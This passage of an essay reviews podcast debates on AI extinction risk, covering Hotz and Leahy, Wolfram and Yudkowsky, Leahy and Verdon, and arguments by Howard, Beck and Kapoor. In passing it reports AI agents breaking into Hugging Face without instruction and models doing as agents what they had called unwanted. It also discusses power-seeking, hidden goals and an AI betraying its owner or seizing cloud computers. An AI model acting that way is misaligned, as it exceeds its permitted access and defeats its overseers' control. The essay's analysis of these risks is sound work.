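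Liron Shapira was harsher, accusing Kapoor in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how evidence should change a person's probabilities. That seems unfair, because Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object to basing costly laws on estimates of extinction risk.

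### Does a forecaster's record help?

Kapoor and Narayanan think that if nobody can justify a P(doom), governments can't rely on forecasters' records on other questions either. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which is better. The two forecasters differ only on rare events, and only slightly, so luck on all the other forecasts hides the difference.

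The figure of a hundred million is misleading because a critic doesn't have to compare total scores, and could look only at the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. In this example, the true probability of those events averages 0.5%, so after 2,000 of them she would have expected about 20 to happen, but only about ten would have. If a forecaster gave 10% to things that really happen one time in a thousand, the error would be clear after about 50 events.

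But Kapoor and Narayanan have a better reason for doubting such records. They point out that someone who is excellent at predicting elections has no special authority on whether aliens will land next year. Skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI doom, and nobody can check whether it does.

A forecaster's track record is more useful for nearer-term questions, such as when AI will reach a certain score or do a certain job. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus writes that stating probabilities lets people track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that such forecasts have a place in policy.

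They also want governments to adopt measures that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. For example, better protection for hospitals and power stations against hackers is worth having whether P(doom) is 0.1% or 10%. But if cheap measures aren't enough, the government again has to base its choice on a probability it can't justify.

### Would controls on AI make things worse?

Howard's argument doesn't depend on an estimate of P(doom). In May 2023 he co-wrote a reply to a public statement by AI scientists and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) says that history suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. When Scarfe asked him about the reply on Machine Learning Street Talk in March 2026, Howard said the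 warnings were wrong about where the danger was.

He argues that the more powerful AI becomes, the more the people who love power will want to monopolise it. Strict controls would leave the most powerful systems with a few companies or a government, so someone who wanted to control them would have only one place to capture. He asked Scarfe whether only Elon Musk or only Donald Trump should have that power.

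*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gives the full argument. It opposes a proposal, by a group that included people from OpenAI and Google, for safety standards and possibly licences for the most advanced models. Howard argues that a language model is a general-purpose tool, like a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. In his view, the only way to prevent misuse would be to keep the model private and let the public use it through a restricted service. People inside the company would still have the whole model, which would make them far more powerful than everyone else.

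Howard also thinks people would get around the controls. A model is a long list of numbers, which a thief can copy, and volunteers could train new models by connecting their home computers. This seems to conflict with his fear of monopoly, since a model that leaks easily is hard to monopolise. He answers that copies would reach governments, big companies and criminals, while law-abiding people would have only the restricted service.

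He would rather regulate what people do with AI. Governments could set rules for dangerous uses such as medicine, hold people liable for harm, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. If an AI system could use a DNA printer to make a pathogen, he would secure the printers. He thinks that would be a big job, but much smaller than policing every computer.

This is a strong case against careless licensing but not against AI doom, and a person with a high P(doom) could accept much of it. Howard warns of a concentration of power so extreme that it could destroy society, which would also be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever reverse it.

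His remedy, giving AI to everyone so that no one owner can dominate the rest, also assumes that AI does what its owner wants. If the claim about goals is right and nobody can reliably control a very capable system, spreading it widely creates more uncontrollable systems. Howard wrote that models "don't do anything themselves", and that developing one can't cause harm because harm requires use. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while their developer was testing them. If Howard counted testing as use, his rules would have to apply inside the laboratories as well, and his position would be much closer to that of the people he was criticising.

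Wide access has a further problem, which Miles discussed on another podcast, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). It is called the unilateralist's curse. When many groups can each do something dangerous on their own, the decision belongs in effect to whichever group worries least. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a model safe to release, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

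1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

Howard would reply that most people are not malicious, and that thousands of well-meaning experts with powerful AI could find and stop the threats. This argument depends on whether defending is about as easy as attacking. In some cases it isn't, since one person could release a virus and billions would need the vaccine. Scarfe raised this imbalance in the interview, but moved on to data privacy before Howard answered.

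AI could also concentrate power without help from regulators. In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar describes one scenario in which a few oligarchs quietly decide what the United States does while everyone else gets richer and doesn't object. Howard's essay describes a similar process, in which companies with the best models use them to build better ones and competitors fall behind. A licensing board captured by those companies would speed this up, but a rule that forced them to let outsiders inspect or use their models might slow it down. So whether regulation concentrates power depends a lot on what it requires.

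Howard is also somewhat sceptical about AI capabilities in the essay, although he says his argument doesn't need this. He tells regulators that "we have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. Waiting to see what AI does would be much riskier without that assurance.

### Beck and the couch potatoes

The last argument is that time and money are limited, so if other dangers from AI are more pressing, people should deal with those before AI doom. The neuroscientist Jeff Beck came close to making this argument in Machine Learning Street Talk's *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (25 January 2026).

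In the transcript of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Jeff Beck*, Beck says he worries a lot more about a malicious person using AI, for example to build a computer virus that takes down the internet, than about people becoming couch potatoes who merely approve or reject what AI produces. He calls the couch potato outcome bad but says he worries about it less than some people do, because humans are remarkably adaptable. He points out that nearly everyone once worked on farms, and that tractors freed most of us to do more interesting things. The show's notes overstate his concern by presenting the couch potatoes as his main fear.

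Beck worries less about AI going rogue because, he says, algorithms "simply do what they are told", and people choose the goals, test the systems in limited settings and monitor them. He thinks we will probably be fine as long as we specify the goal and understand it.

The claim about goals is that this condition may not hold, because a system may not learn the goal its makers specify. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to.

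He proposes taking an AI system's goals from human behaviour and changing them in small steps, but this safeguard doesn't close the gap. It relies on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which a programmer calculates a reward that would make people's observed behaviour likely. An AI system that pursued this reward should leave the world roughly as it is. But the technique only improves the reward, and a system trained on it can still learn to pursue something else.

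The dangers Beck describes also partly overlap with AI doom, which weakens the argument for treating them as competing concerns. A malicious person could use a very capable AI to cause a catastrophe. If people come to depend on AI so much that they no longer understand what it is doing, they will be worse at noticing when something is wrong. Howard told Scarfe that this loss of competence is the risk from current AI that worries him most.

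Take the imaginary person who gave the capability claim 80% and the other three claims even chances, for a P(doom) of 10%. If she decided that dependence on AI raised the chance of people failing to correct it from 50% to 70%, her total would become

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 14%.

Beck is more hopeful. He thinks people are too interested in how the world works to ever stop trying to understand it, and he says this is more a belief about humans than about AI.

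## How does Machine Learning Street Talk stage a debate?

Beck gave his views to an interviewer, but Scarfe occasionally has two guests debate each other. In 2023 he hosted a debate between George Hotz, a programmer famous for hacking the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Scarfe announced it as a fight, but both men thought that superintelligence was coming and that it was dangerous, and they mostly argued about who should have it. They ran out of time just as they reached their biggest disagreement, which was whether anyone can make an AI system care about people.

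### "Carnage on the battlefield"

Scarfe introduced Hotz as "the James Bond of Silicon Valley" and Leahy as the "steadfast Sentinel of AI Safety", who had declared that "we're super fucked". He likened the debate to a boxing match, asking Leahy not to go down in the fourth round because he wanted the fight to go the distance. The debate would last 90 minutes, with a ten-minute opening from each man, and Scarfe would step in only if it got out of hand. He took no live questions because "we want to maximize the carnage on the battlefield".

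Hotz began, "We're super, super fucked. I think I agree with you." Leahy replied that it had been a short fight.

Hotz and Leahy each had ten minutes to open, but neither used all of it, and afterward they just talked. The Munk Debate a few weeks earlier had given its speakers a statement to argue for or against. Hotz and Leahy had no such statement, so neither had to defend a fixed side, and both changed their positions as they went along. But nobody was responsible for keeping them on the subject.

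### Two fears

Hotz expected computers to pass human intelligence, and thought something else would get there if language models couldn't. He pointed out that people changed little between 1980 and 2020, while computers changed greatly from the Apple II to the modern MacBook.

He feared that a government or a few companies would have a superintelligence and he wouldn't. He compared this to a chicken farm, where one man rules many chickens because he is cleverer. Size doesn't matter, he said, since people rule cows too. He wanted AI to be open source, so that everyone could download and run one to defend themselves. He called alignment a political challenge and said he wasn't worried about it as a technical one, because his own computer was aligned with him even though Google and OpenAI weren't.

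Leahy agreed that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist would be horrible, perhaps worse than extinction, but he didn't think anyone would get a controllable one. He expected several superintelligences that would fight or work with one another and ignore humans, unless researchers first solved some very hard technical problems. He thought a group of smart people could solve the control problem in about ten years, but that they had a deadline.

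Hotz's remedy, like Howard's, only works if owners can control their AI systems. If they can't, people are no better off with many rival systems than with one.

Hotz replied that a thousand AI systems would be inconsistent and pull society in every direction, so they would never agree to kill everyone. Leahy said they wouldn't have to agree, because each could do something random that left no room for humans. Hotz then compared the systems to political parties, saying that if the liberals decided to wipe people out, the conservatives would strongly oppose it. Such opposition would help only if somebody had made some of the powerful systems want humans to survive.

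Leahy also tested the idea of a personal AI bodyguard. He asked whether Hotz could make a version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, that nobody could jailbreak, meaning trick into ignoring its rules. Hotz said no, but he distinguished this from alignment. He said an aligned AI is on your side by default, whether or not somebody can fool it. Leahy accepted this as a useful distinction. But Hotz added that a weaker intelligence can never hold out against a stronger one. By that reasoning, the bodyguard is useless once somebody else has a much better AI.

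### Tigers, Somalia and the kitchen weapon

Leahy was the more optimistic of the two about politics, which he said was unusual for him. He called coordination a technology that people can improve. He contrasted adult male chimpanzees from rival bands, which tend to attack each other when they meet, with a video he had seen of a politician screaming in another's face in parliament without anyone throwing a punch. Hotz thought the politicians' restraint showed fear, since nobody has a chance against the FBI, while a chimpanzee has some chance against another chimpanzee.

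Leahy asked whether the typical person was more afraid in the United States or in Somalia, which he described as having no government. Hotz conceded that Americans were less afraid, but said, "In Somalia, you have a chance." When Leahy asked why he didn't live there, Hotz compared himself to a tiger that stays in the zoo because the food is easy to get. He also thought he had a better chance in America of building an AI that could get him a spaceship off the planet.

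They spent about 17 of the 90 minutes on this and on the relative strength of China and America. They returned to AI after somebody commented that the language model's temperature was too high. (Temperature is the setting that makes a model's output more random.)

Leahy and Hotz returned to the political argument more usefully near the end, when Leahy imagined a weapon that anyone could build from kitchen tools and that would destroy the universe. Hotz said everyone would then be dead whatever they did. Leahy thought people might still agree to give up a little freedom and not build it. Hotz accepted that a small group could make such a pact, but he thought a global one would take an "unbelievable degree of tyranny", and he would rather die.

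No fact about AI can change that preference. Whether large-scale restraint requires tyranny is a question about history, but neither man examined any historical examples. Hotz went on to accept that humanity will eventually discover a doomsday device and that AI will make this happen sooner, but he still preferred open-source AI to a pause.

### A limit on computing power

Leahy had proposed a temporary cap on how much computation anyone could use to train a model. Hotz thought the cap was far too low, but he said that no organisation should control 51% of the world's computing power, and that perhaps none should have more than 20%.

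Leahy called this sensible if everyone had equally good software and defending was about as easy as attacking, but he doubted both conditions. He thought more than a hundred organisations already had enough computing power to "break the world" if they found the right software.

If he was right, Hotz's cap would do nothing about the danger that worried Leahy. A hundred organisations can't each have more than 1% of the world's computing power, so the dangerous amount could be no more than 1%, and a cap of 20% would allow at least 20 times as much. The cap would also rise as the world built more computers. It would keep power balanced, as Hotz wanted, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building a system that nobody could control.

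But Leahy gave no evidence for his figure, and Hotz doubted it. Hotz said software and hardware have improved at similar speeds, so he expected a clever discovery to make AI ten times more efficient, not a million times. Leahy also thought a sudden leap unlikely, but he couldn't rule one out, because a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans have reached the moon. He wanted a pause of a few years to find out more.

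Hotz objected that people who want a pause assume the world is safe without AI, even though it is full of nuclear weapons. He gave the example of comma.ai, his driver-assistance company, arguing that a device that causes one accident but prevents five makes driving safer. Leahy said he had never thought the existing risk was zero. Kapoor's point about insurance applies to Hotz's comparison too, since nobody has accident records for AI catastrophes.

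Neither man was frightened of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Both said they would worry more about a system of similar ability that had learned like MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered games by playing against itself. Developers have since moved partway toward that method by rewarding language models for successful answers as well as training them to imitate human writing.

### Hotz concedes that AI would seek power

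About 80 minutes in, Leahy said that a system good at achieving goals would seek power by default. Hotz made the usual objection that the human desire for power comes from evolution, which AI hasn't gone through.

Leahy answered with an example of instrumental convergence from chess. A chess program will give up a pawn for a queen because a queen helps it win, though nobody gave it the goal of collecting queens. Hotz accepted the point within about three minutes and said he "shouldn't have challenged that". He now called power-seeking inevitable in a powerful optimiser, though he didn't expect it to emerge from GPT.

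He had given up one of the most common objections to AI doom in front of an audience that had been promised a heated argument. That seems very unlikely in a formal debate, where a speaker loses points by agreeing.

Hotz then argued that seeking power isn't the same as getting it. He said that he seeks power himself and other people stop him. He also said an AI a hundred times smarter than us could take over all of Microsoft's cloud computers today, but not if Microsoft had an equally smart AI checking its security.

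Leahy asked why Hotz's own AI wouldn't manipulate him. Hotz said he couldn't stop the AI if it decided that betraying him was a good move. His plan was to "be nice to it, treat it as an equal, and hope for the best". Leahy admired the consistency but thought an AI wouldn't care how nice anyone was unless somebody worked out how to make it care. If somebody did, Leahy would be willing to talk about accelerating. Hotz doubted that this was technically possible but said there might not be time to discuss it, and the debate ended less than two minutes later.

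A more active moderator could have helped here. Hotz said halfway through that alignment wasn't a hard problem, because an AI is aligned with whoever owns the computer and develops the software. By the end he doubted that anyone could make an AI care about its owner. Perhaps he meant that it would obey its owner without caring, but then his worry that it might betray him makes little sense. Leahy never asked about the contradiction, and Scarfe had promised to stay out of the debate.

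Machine Learning Street Talk's written summary is a much better guide to the debate than Scarfe's introduction. The summary presents two people who agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what to do. Hotz came closest to risk scepticism when he said that killing all of humanity is "really, really hard" and, for the foreseeable future, would require a malicious person. But he also said that "we're gonna probably blow ourselves up".

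### Wolfram and Yudkowsky

In November 2024 Scarfe tried a long conversation without the boxing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, talked for four hours and 18 minutes. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity because its goals may diverge from ours. Wolfram acknowledged some risk but questioned whether AI would develop such goals.

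Yudkowsky and Wolfram disagreed even about what to call the subject. MIRI (2025), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that he objects to the phrase "AI risk" because nobody would call an asteroid heading straight for Earth a "risk". His comparison assumes that the outcome of AI can be predicted the way astronomers calculate an asteroid's path, which Wolfram doubted.

Wolfram's favourite idea is computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to find out what some systems will do, even those with simple rules, is to run them step by step. Wolfram (2023) wrote in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* that this makes it hard to predict how the history of AI will unfold. Irreducibility is a good reason to distrust detailed forecasts of doom, and equally a reason to distrust promises that a new system will be safe. It doesn't rule out broad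 predictions, just as we can tell which way a river flows without working out every eddy.

Listeners were frustrated by the first part of the conversation. In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a listener who thinks AI will probably kill everyone complains that Wolfram kept digressing into physics and the meaning of words like "wanting". When Yudkowsky said AI would do bad things, Wolfram would ask what "bad" was. A commenter recalls Yudkowsky saying, roughly, that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram wanted to define fire first.

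These readers mostly share Yudkowsky's fears, so they may be hard on Wolfram. But *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, gives a similar account without taking sides. The blogger found much of the early talk tangential but thought the two men did "find one another by the 4th hour". He had expected them to talk past each other much more.

According to the LessWrong post, Wolfram eventually worked out for himself how accidental quirks of training could give an AI a goal that nobody intended. This idea is close to the mesa-optimiser that Kilcher had mocked a year earlier, and it isn't too obscure for a newcomer to reach by asking questions. Wolfram and his opponent then discussed whether a goal picked at random would be deadly if a very capable system pursued it.

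This was the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Wolfram, and they didn't settle it. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all such goals would be deadly. Wolfram's intuition, as the listener understood it, was that AI goals might be like the shapes of mollusc shells, which come in almost every possible form, each with some place in nature. This resembles Hotz's picture of many AI systems keeping one another in check, and it has the same gap, because humans may lose their place even if every AI finds one.

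According to another commenter, Wolfram said at the end that he understood Yudkowsky's argument better and "could be convinced". He also asked for firmer calculations, since the two didn't share intuitions. Their disagreement was more precise than when they started, but the chapter on goals and alignment begins after two hours and 50 minutes, by which time many viewers will have left.

### Debates in 2025 and 2026

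MLST's more recent episodes rarely feature debates between opposing sides on the danger of AI. In June 2025 it hosted a two-hour discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, Gary Marcus and Dan Hendrycks on the "red lines" that AI might cross. The panel at least included opposing views on capabilities, since Marcus is a sceptic and Kokotajlo expects very rapid progress.

In May 2026 Keith Duggar, a host of Machine Learning Street Talk, himself debated Brad Carson, who argued for regulating AI. Carson is a former congressman and Pentagon official who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Duggar spent "roughly eighty minutes pushing back", according to the channel.

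Carson gave a historical example of restraint, which Hotz and Leahy had not done. He cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, which, according to the episode notes, halted research on recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms). Scientists had already paused some experiments the year before, and the conference let most of that work resume under safety rules. The example still counts against Hotz, because scientists organised the pause without a tyrant. It is weaker evidence about AI, since there were far fewer people to persuade and much less money at stake. Carson's other example, Western control over the chips that AI needs, is closer to the present problem.

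According to the notes, Duggar then moved the conversation to military targeting. If a program wrongly gives someone a score of 0.73 for being a combatant and a strike follows, nobody can court-martial the program. Who is accountable is an important question, but Carson's claim that dangerous AI can be restrained doesn't depend on the answer.

On Doom Debates, Shapira looks for the crux more deliberately. In one episode he asks for his opponent's P(doom) within five minutes, reaches what he calls "our core disagreement" at eight and a half minutes, and later sets aside time to list the cruxes. For a live event in Berkeley in June 2026, *Will AI actually destroy humanity* (Shapira, 2026), he divided his case into three claims: that godlike AI is coming soon, that nobody will align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if somebody did. Audience members took turns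 challenging each claim and voted on when to replace the challenger.

This would have suited Hotz and Leahy, who broadly agreed on the first claim and could have spent most of the 90 minutes on the other two. The drawback is that Shapira is both host and contestant. In Doom Debates' *Robin Hanson Highlights and Post-Debate Analysis* (2024), he reviews his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, decides that they did find the cruxes, and explains why he still thinks he is right. He also uses better arguments that he thought of afterwards, when Hanson wasn't there to answer.

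### Does MLST seek diverse views?

Machine Learning Street Talk says it believes in "intellectual diversity in AI", and its guests disagree widely about catastrophic risk. Before 2025 they included Miles, who is worried about it, and Kapoor, who distrusts P(doom) figures. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, also debated Leahy on the channel. According to the channel's summary, Bach expects AI to become part of everything, including human minds and bodies.

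Most episodes in Machine Learning Street Talk's list for October 2024 to November 2026 are about science or engineering. The interviews below are the main ones since the start of 2025 with guests who have a clear position on the danger from AI or study it directly.

| Guest | Date | Position or work |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | January 2025 | Sees an existential threat; wants safe AI without agency |
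| Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour | March 2025 | Warn that the race to superintelligence could end in extinction |
| Dan Hendrycks | August 2025 | Treats superintelligence as a threat to national security |
| Jeff Beck | January 2026 | Worries more about malicious people than about rogue AI |
| Jeremy Howard | March 2026 | Fears that controls on AI would concentrate power |
| Beth Barnes and David Rein, METR | May 2026 | Measure how quickly AI is improving |
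| Michael I. Jordan | May 2026 | Calls AGI mostly a public-relations term |
| Brad Carson | May 2026 | Thinks governments can still restrain dangerous AI |
| Apollo Research | July 2026 | Tests models for hidden goals |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen | September 2026 | Co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that can end in extinction |

A viewer who watched all of these would hear the case for AI doom from some of its best-known supporters. The guest list is therefore largely as diverse as MLST claims, and people who think of it as a channel for sceptics are probably remembering its earlier years.

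Some of the 2026 guests also brought evidence, which the staged debates mostly lacked. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, the guests in the METR episode discussed models that can explain in a chat why some behaviour is unwanted, then do it anyway when working as agents. This counts against the hope that a model trained on human writing will absorb human purposes, because a model can evidently learn what people want without acting on it. Barnes also said that whether AI is overhyped now has little to do with whether it will be a big deal later. Two weeks afterwards, Jordan argued that science-fiction stories about AI mislead young engineers and that safety belongs to a whole system of people and machines. Nobody put Barnes's evidence to him in person, because they appeared in separate episodes.

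Not all of the money comes from people who want faster AI. Machine Learning Street Talk says it made the Apollo episode in partnership with Apollo but kept full editorial control. Apollo studies whether models behave well only because they expect a reward. The channel also disclosed that Carson's group has backers linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI catastrophe. But Tufa AI Labs sponsored the Wolfram and Yudkowsky episode and used the notes to recruit machine learning engineers.

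The hosts' idea of balance is less convincing. In April 2024 they published extra interviews from the day Leahy debated Guillaume Verdon, under the title *Connor Leahy* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2024). They added a disclaimer that they endorsed neither effective accelerationism nor existential risk from AI agents, and considered both views "quite extreme". Effective accelerationism is a programme for going faster, while existential risk is a claim about what could happen, so it is misleading to make them sound like opposite ends of one scale with sensible people in the middle. Hotz, for example, accepted much of the claim about risk and still wanted to go faster.

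## What did Connor Leahy and Guillaume Verdon argue, and what did they settle?

On 3 February 2024, Machine Learning Street Talk released a three-hour debate between Connor Leahy, who had already faced Hotz on the show, and Guillaume Verdon, co-founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc). Verdon accepted that some technologies might need to be banned and that growth wasn't the only thing he valued. Leahy wanted institutions to restrict AI but said he didn't trust today's institutions with powerful technology. They didn't settle how dangerous AI is, when restrictions should start, or who should impose them.

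### The two men in early 2024

Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, the volunteer group that released GPT-J, which Kilcher later turned into GPT-4chan. He then founded Conjecture and was still running it at the time of the debate. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) covers Conjecture's main proposal, cognitive emulation (CoEm). The idea was to build AI that reasons in roughly the steps a person would, so that its makers could understand it and keep it from becoming much more capable than they intended.

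Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on black holes and cosmology before moving into quantum computing. According to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's laboratory for ambitious projects, and then started the computer hardware company Extropic. He also wrote anonymously on Twitter as "Based Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, until Forbes revealed his identity in late 2023.

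Verdon meant the account to change how people think. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, a transcript of a live audio discussion, he says he found he could affect the future most through the technology he was building at Extropic and through culture. He thought Elon Musk had also learned not to ignore culture. Lonsdale describes e/acc as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements".

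Both men had a stake in the outcome. Verdon's company, Extropic, would benefit if people built AI quickly, while Leahy's company, Conjecture, would benefit if they worried about it.

MLST's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) introduces Leahy as "the world's second-most famous AI doomer". The host again left the speakers mostly alone. This time Leahy asked most of the questions for the first two hours, so the debate examined Verdon's philosophy much more closely than Leahy's.

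### A god made of thermodynamics

Writing as Beff Jezos, Verdon said, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us," in a post quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). The god is a joke, but Verdon claims support from physics, particularly the Crooks fluctuation theorem.

The theorem compares a process with the same process running backwards. A dropped egg breaks, and the pieces never jump back together, although the laws governing each molecule would allow it. Breaking the egg produces entropy, which is roughly a measure of how widely energy has spread out. If a process produces σ units of entropy, then

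probability of running forwards ÷ probability of running backwards = e^σ.

A process that produces 10 units is about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely to run forwards as backwards. An egg produces far more than 10 units.

The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that this helps explain life. Matter in a steady flow of energy, such as sunlight, may tend to arrange itself in ways that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. Plants do this, animals that eat plants do more, and an industrial economy does more still. Supporters of e/acc see intelligence and free markets as the latest stage of the same process. They conclude that people should help it along by building more, using more energy and spreading through space.

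The physics argument is weaker when applied beyond the egg example. The theorem compares a process with its own reverse. It doesn't predict which of two different futures will happen, or imply that the one producing more entropy will last. Forests still exist, for example, even though a fire can release in a day energy that the trees took a century to store.

A bigger problem is the step from "systems tend to grow" to "growth is good". Bacteria in a wound also tend to grow, and doctors try to stop them. Nobody would need a movement to promote growth if physics made it inevitable, and if people can choose to slow it down, they need something other than physics to decide whether they should.

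Even Verdon doesn't seem to value energy use for its own sake. The sun gives off more energy in one second than humanity uses in several hundred thousand years, but nobody in e/acc thinks the sun is a greater achievement than civilisation. The movement's founding text says it has no "particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", which critics read as indifference to human extinction. But a commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon, saying he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. If so, he values consciousness for reasons that don't come from thermodynamics.

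### Should people ban any technology?

Leahy began by asking whether any technology should ever be banned. They discussed the question for about 15 minutes, and Verdon approached it from several directions before agreeing that a ban could be right in some cases.

The answer mattered because of how Leahy likes to argue. He explained afterwards on Twitter that he often asks people to accept something for the sake of argument. For instance, he might ask whether they would agree that nobody should publish advanced AI if it really were that dangerous. If they say no, there is no point in spending an hour on the danger, because no amount of it would change their conclusion. If they say yes, the danger is what they disagree about. He complained that the method fails when somebody takes 20 minutes to answer yes or no.

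Verdon had some reason to be slow to answer. Someone who agrees that an imaginary technology should be banned can find a few minutes later that he seems to have agreed to ban AI. But Verdon could have said yes at once and added that he didn't think AI was such a technology, which would have taken them directly to the subject of the debate.

They then discussed leaded petrol, a real case in which growth did great harm. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it made engines run better. The lead poisoned people who had never bought petrol and damaged children's brains. Drivers got the benefit and mostly didn't pay for the harm, so competition gave the companies little reason to stop.

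One of e/acc's central hopes is that markets naturally push AI towards what people want, and the commenter who defended Verdon thought this was the main point on which the two sides differed. Markets do this fairly well when buyers can see a defect and suffer from it. For example, a company whose chatbot insults its customers will lose them. But if an AI system puts strangers at risk, its buyers may not know or care, so the market may not correct the problem.

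But the history of leaded petrol also supports Verdon's distrust of officials. In the 1920s a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good reason to prohibit it, and the American government didn't start phasing it out until the 1970s. Governments eventually fixed the mistake, but people who fear AI doom think a mistake with AI might leave nobody to fix it.

### Would e/acc destroy the universe?

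Leahy took one example from physics, Verdon's own field. Physicists think empty space might be a "false vacuum", meaning it is stable for now but not in its lowest possible energy state. If some part of it dropped to the lower state, the change would spread outward at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including atoms. Leahy asked what people should do if somebody found a way to set this off, and whether they should hide the discovery.

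About an hour later, Leahy used the example against e/acc. Verdon had said the movement aims to maximise free energy, the energy available to do useful work. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the vacuum, since this would release an enormous amount of energy.

Some viewers thought this was an unfair trick, because any value sounds mad if you push it far enough. Someone who likes puppies, for example, doesn't want to cover the Earth with them. People who value something usually value other things too and will make sensible exceptions.

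But the question was fairer to ask Verdon than most people, because he had claimed that his values came from physics, and an equation doesn't include sensible exceptions. He also seems to have misspoken, since physical systems tend to use up free energy, not maximise it, and his writing is mostly about using it up faster. If that is the goal, the collapse looks like a success, at least briefly.

Verdon had a good reply available, which was that nobody would survive a vacuum collapse to harness its energy, and the growth of civilisation would end at once. But this reply implies that civilisation is what matters and energy is only a means to it. During the debate, Verdon briefly said that growth and free energy weren't his only ultimate values. That was probably Leahy's most useful result, because if Verdon cares who is around to enjoy the growth, he has the same reason for caution as everybody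 else.

Verdon answered Leahy's vacuum example by asking what would happen if there were dangerous aliens. A civilisation that had held back its technology might be unable to defend itself. They spent only two minutes on this, but it was a proper reply, because going slowly can also kill people, whether through an alien attack or, more plausibly, a pandemic that better medicine would have stopped. Imagining a technology that destroys everything was therefore not enough for Leahy to win the argument. He also had to show that the danger from AI was greater than the danger from doing without it.

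### Puppies and friendship

Leahy said he valued puppies, happiness and friendship, not growth. When Verdon asked why he liked friendship, and suggested that evolution had made people like it, Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought".

He was right about the logic. Evolution may explain why people like their friends, but it doesn't follow that friendship is good only because it helped our ancestors survive, or that people should give it up if it stops being useful. People also evolved a taste for sugar, and they can decide to eat less of it.

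Verdon's question still raises a possibility that Leahy needed to address. If human values came from competition and growth, a society that stopped growing might lose the conditions that sustain them. This is a factual claim that historical evidence could support or weaken, so pointing out the error in logic doesn't refute it. Leahy repeated his objection about the logic so often that at least one viewer thought he was avoiding the discussion.

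### Should anyone publish the plans for an F-16?

More than an hour into the debate, Leahy asked whether the designs for the F-16, an American fighter jet, should be open source. Verdon didn't answer directly, and Leahy pressed him. When Verdon treated the question as an argument, Leahy said he was only testing his intuition. He then asked whether people should publish an AI that could design an F-16.

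The answer to the first question settles the second only if publishing the AI is about as dangerous as publishing the plans. A person might keep the plans secret and still publish the AI, because the AI could also design ambulances and water pumps. Someone with the plans would still need a factory, jet engines, missiles and a trained pilot. So the F-16 is a poor example for Leahy, whose argument depends on something that is dangerous as soon as people know how to make it.

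A virus would have been a better example than a fighter jet. A state can defeat someone with a machine gun because it has far more guns, but defenders have no such advantage against a virus. Verdon's case for open AI depends on the balance between offence and defence, as do Howard's and Hotz's, and nobody can measure that balance by thinking about fighter jets. The debate did go on to discuss offence and defence for about eight minutes.

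### Rolling the dice

Leahy made his main argument most clearly towards the end. He said he couldn't name the date of a disaster or the machine that would cause it, but that "eventually you roll death" if people keep rolling dice with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces.

He also put this more technically, saying the world is "non-ergodic". In an ergodic gamble, what happens to one person over a long time matches the average over many people. Suppose instead that a game doubles your money on five faces of a die and kills you on the sixth. If a thousand people play ten rounds, about 160 survive, each with 1,024 times their original money. Average wealth rises about 165-fold, even counting the dead as having nothing. But humanity is in the position of a single player, who has an 84% chance of being dead after ten rounds.

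The natural reply to Leahy is that technology has made people much better off since the Industrial Revolution and has not wiped out humanity. This record is good evidence that most technologies are safe enough, but weaker evidence about the most dangerous ones, because people can only observe it if they survived. Leahy also said that the world had twice come close to nuclear war by accident, and that one person had prevented it each time.

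His argument does depend on the risk staying roughly the same, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new technology brings a 1% chance of extinction every decade. The chance of surviving 100 decades is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%,

and after 500 decades it is below 1%. But if people make each decade 5% safer than the one before, the risk goes from 1% to 0.95%, then to about 0.9%, and so on. Added up over all future time, it is small enough that humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving for ever.

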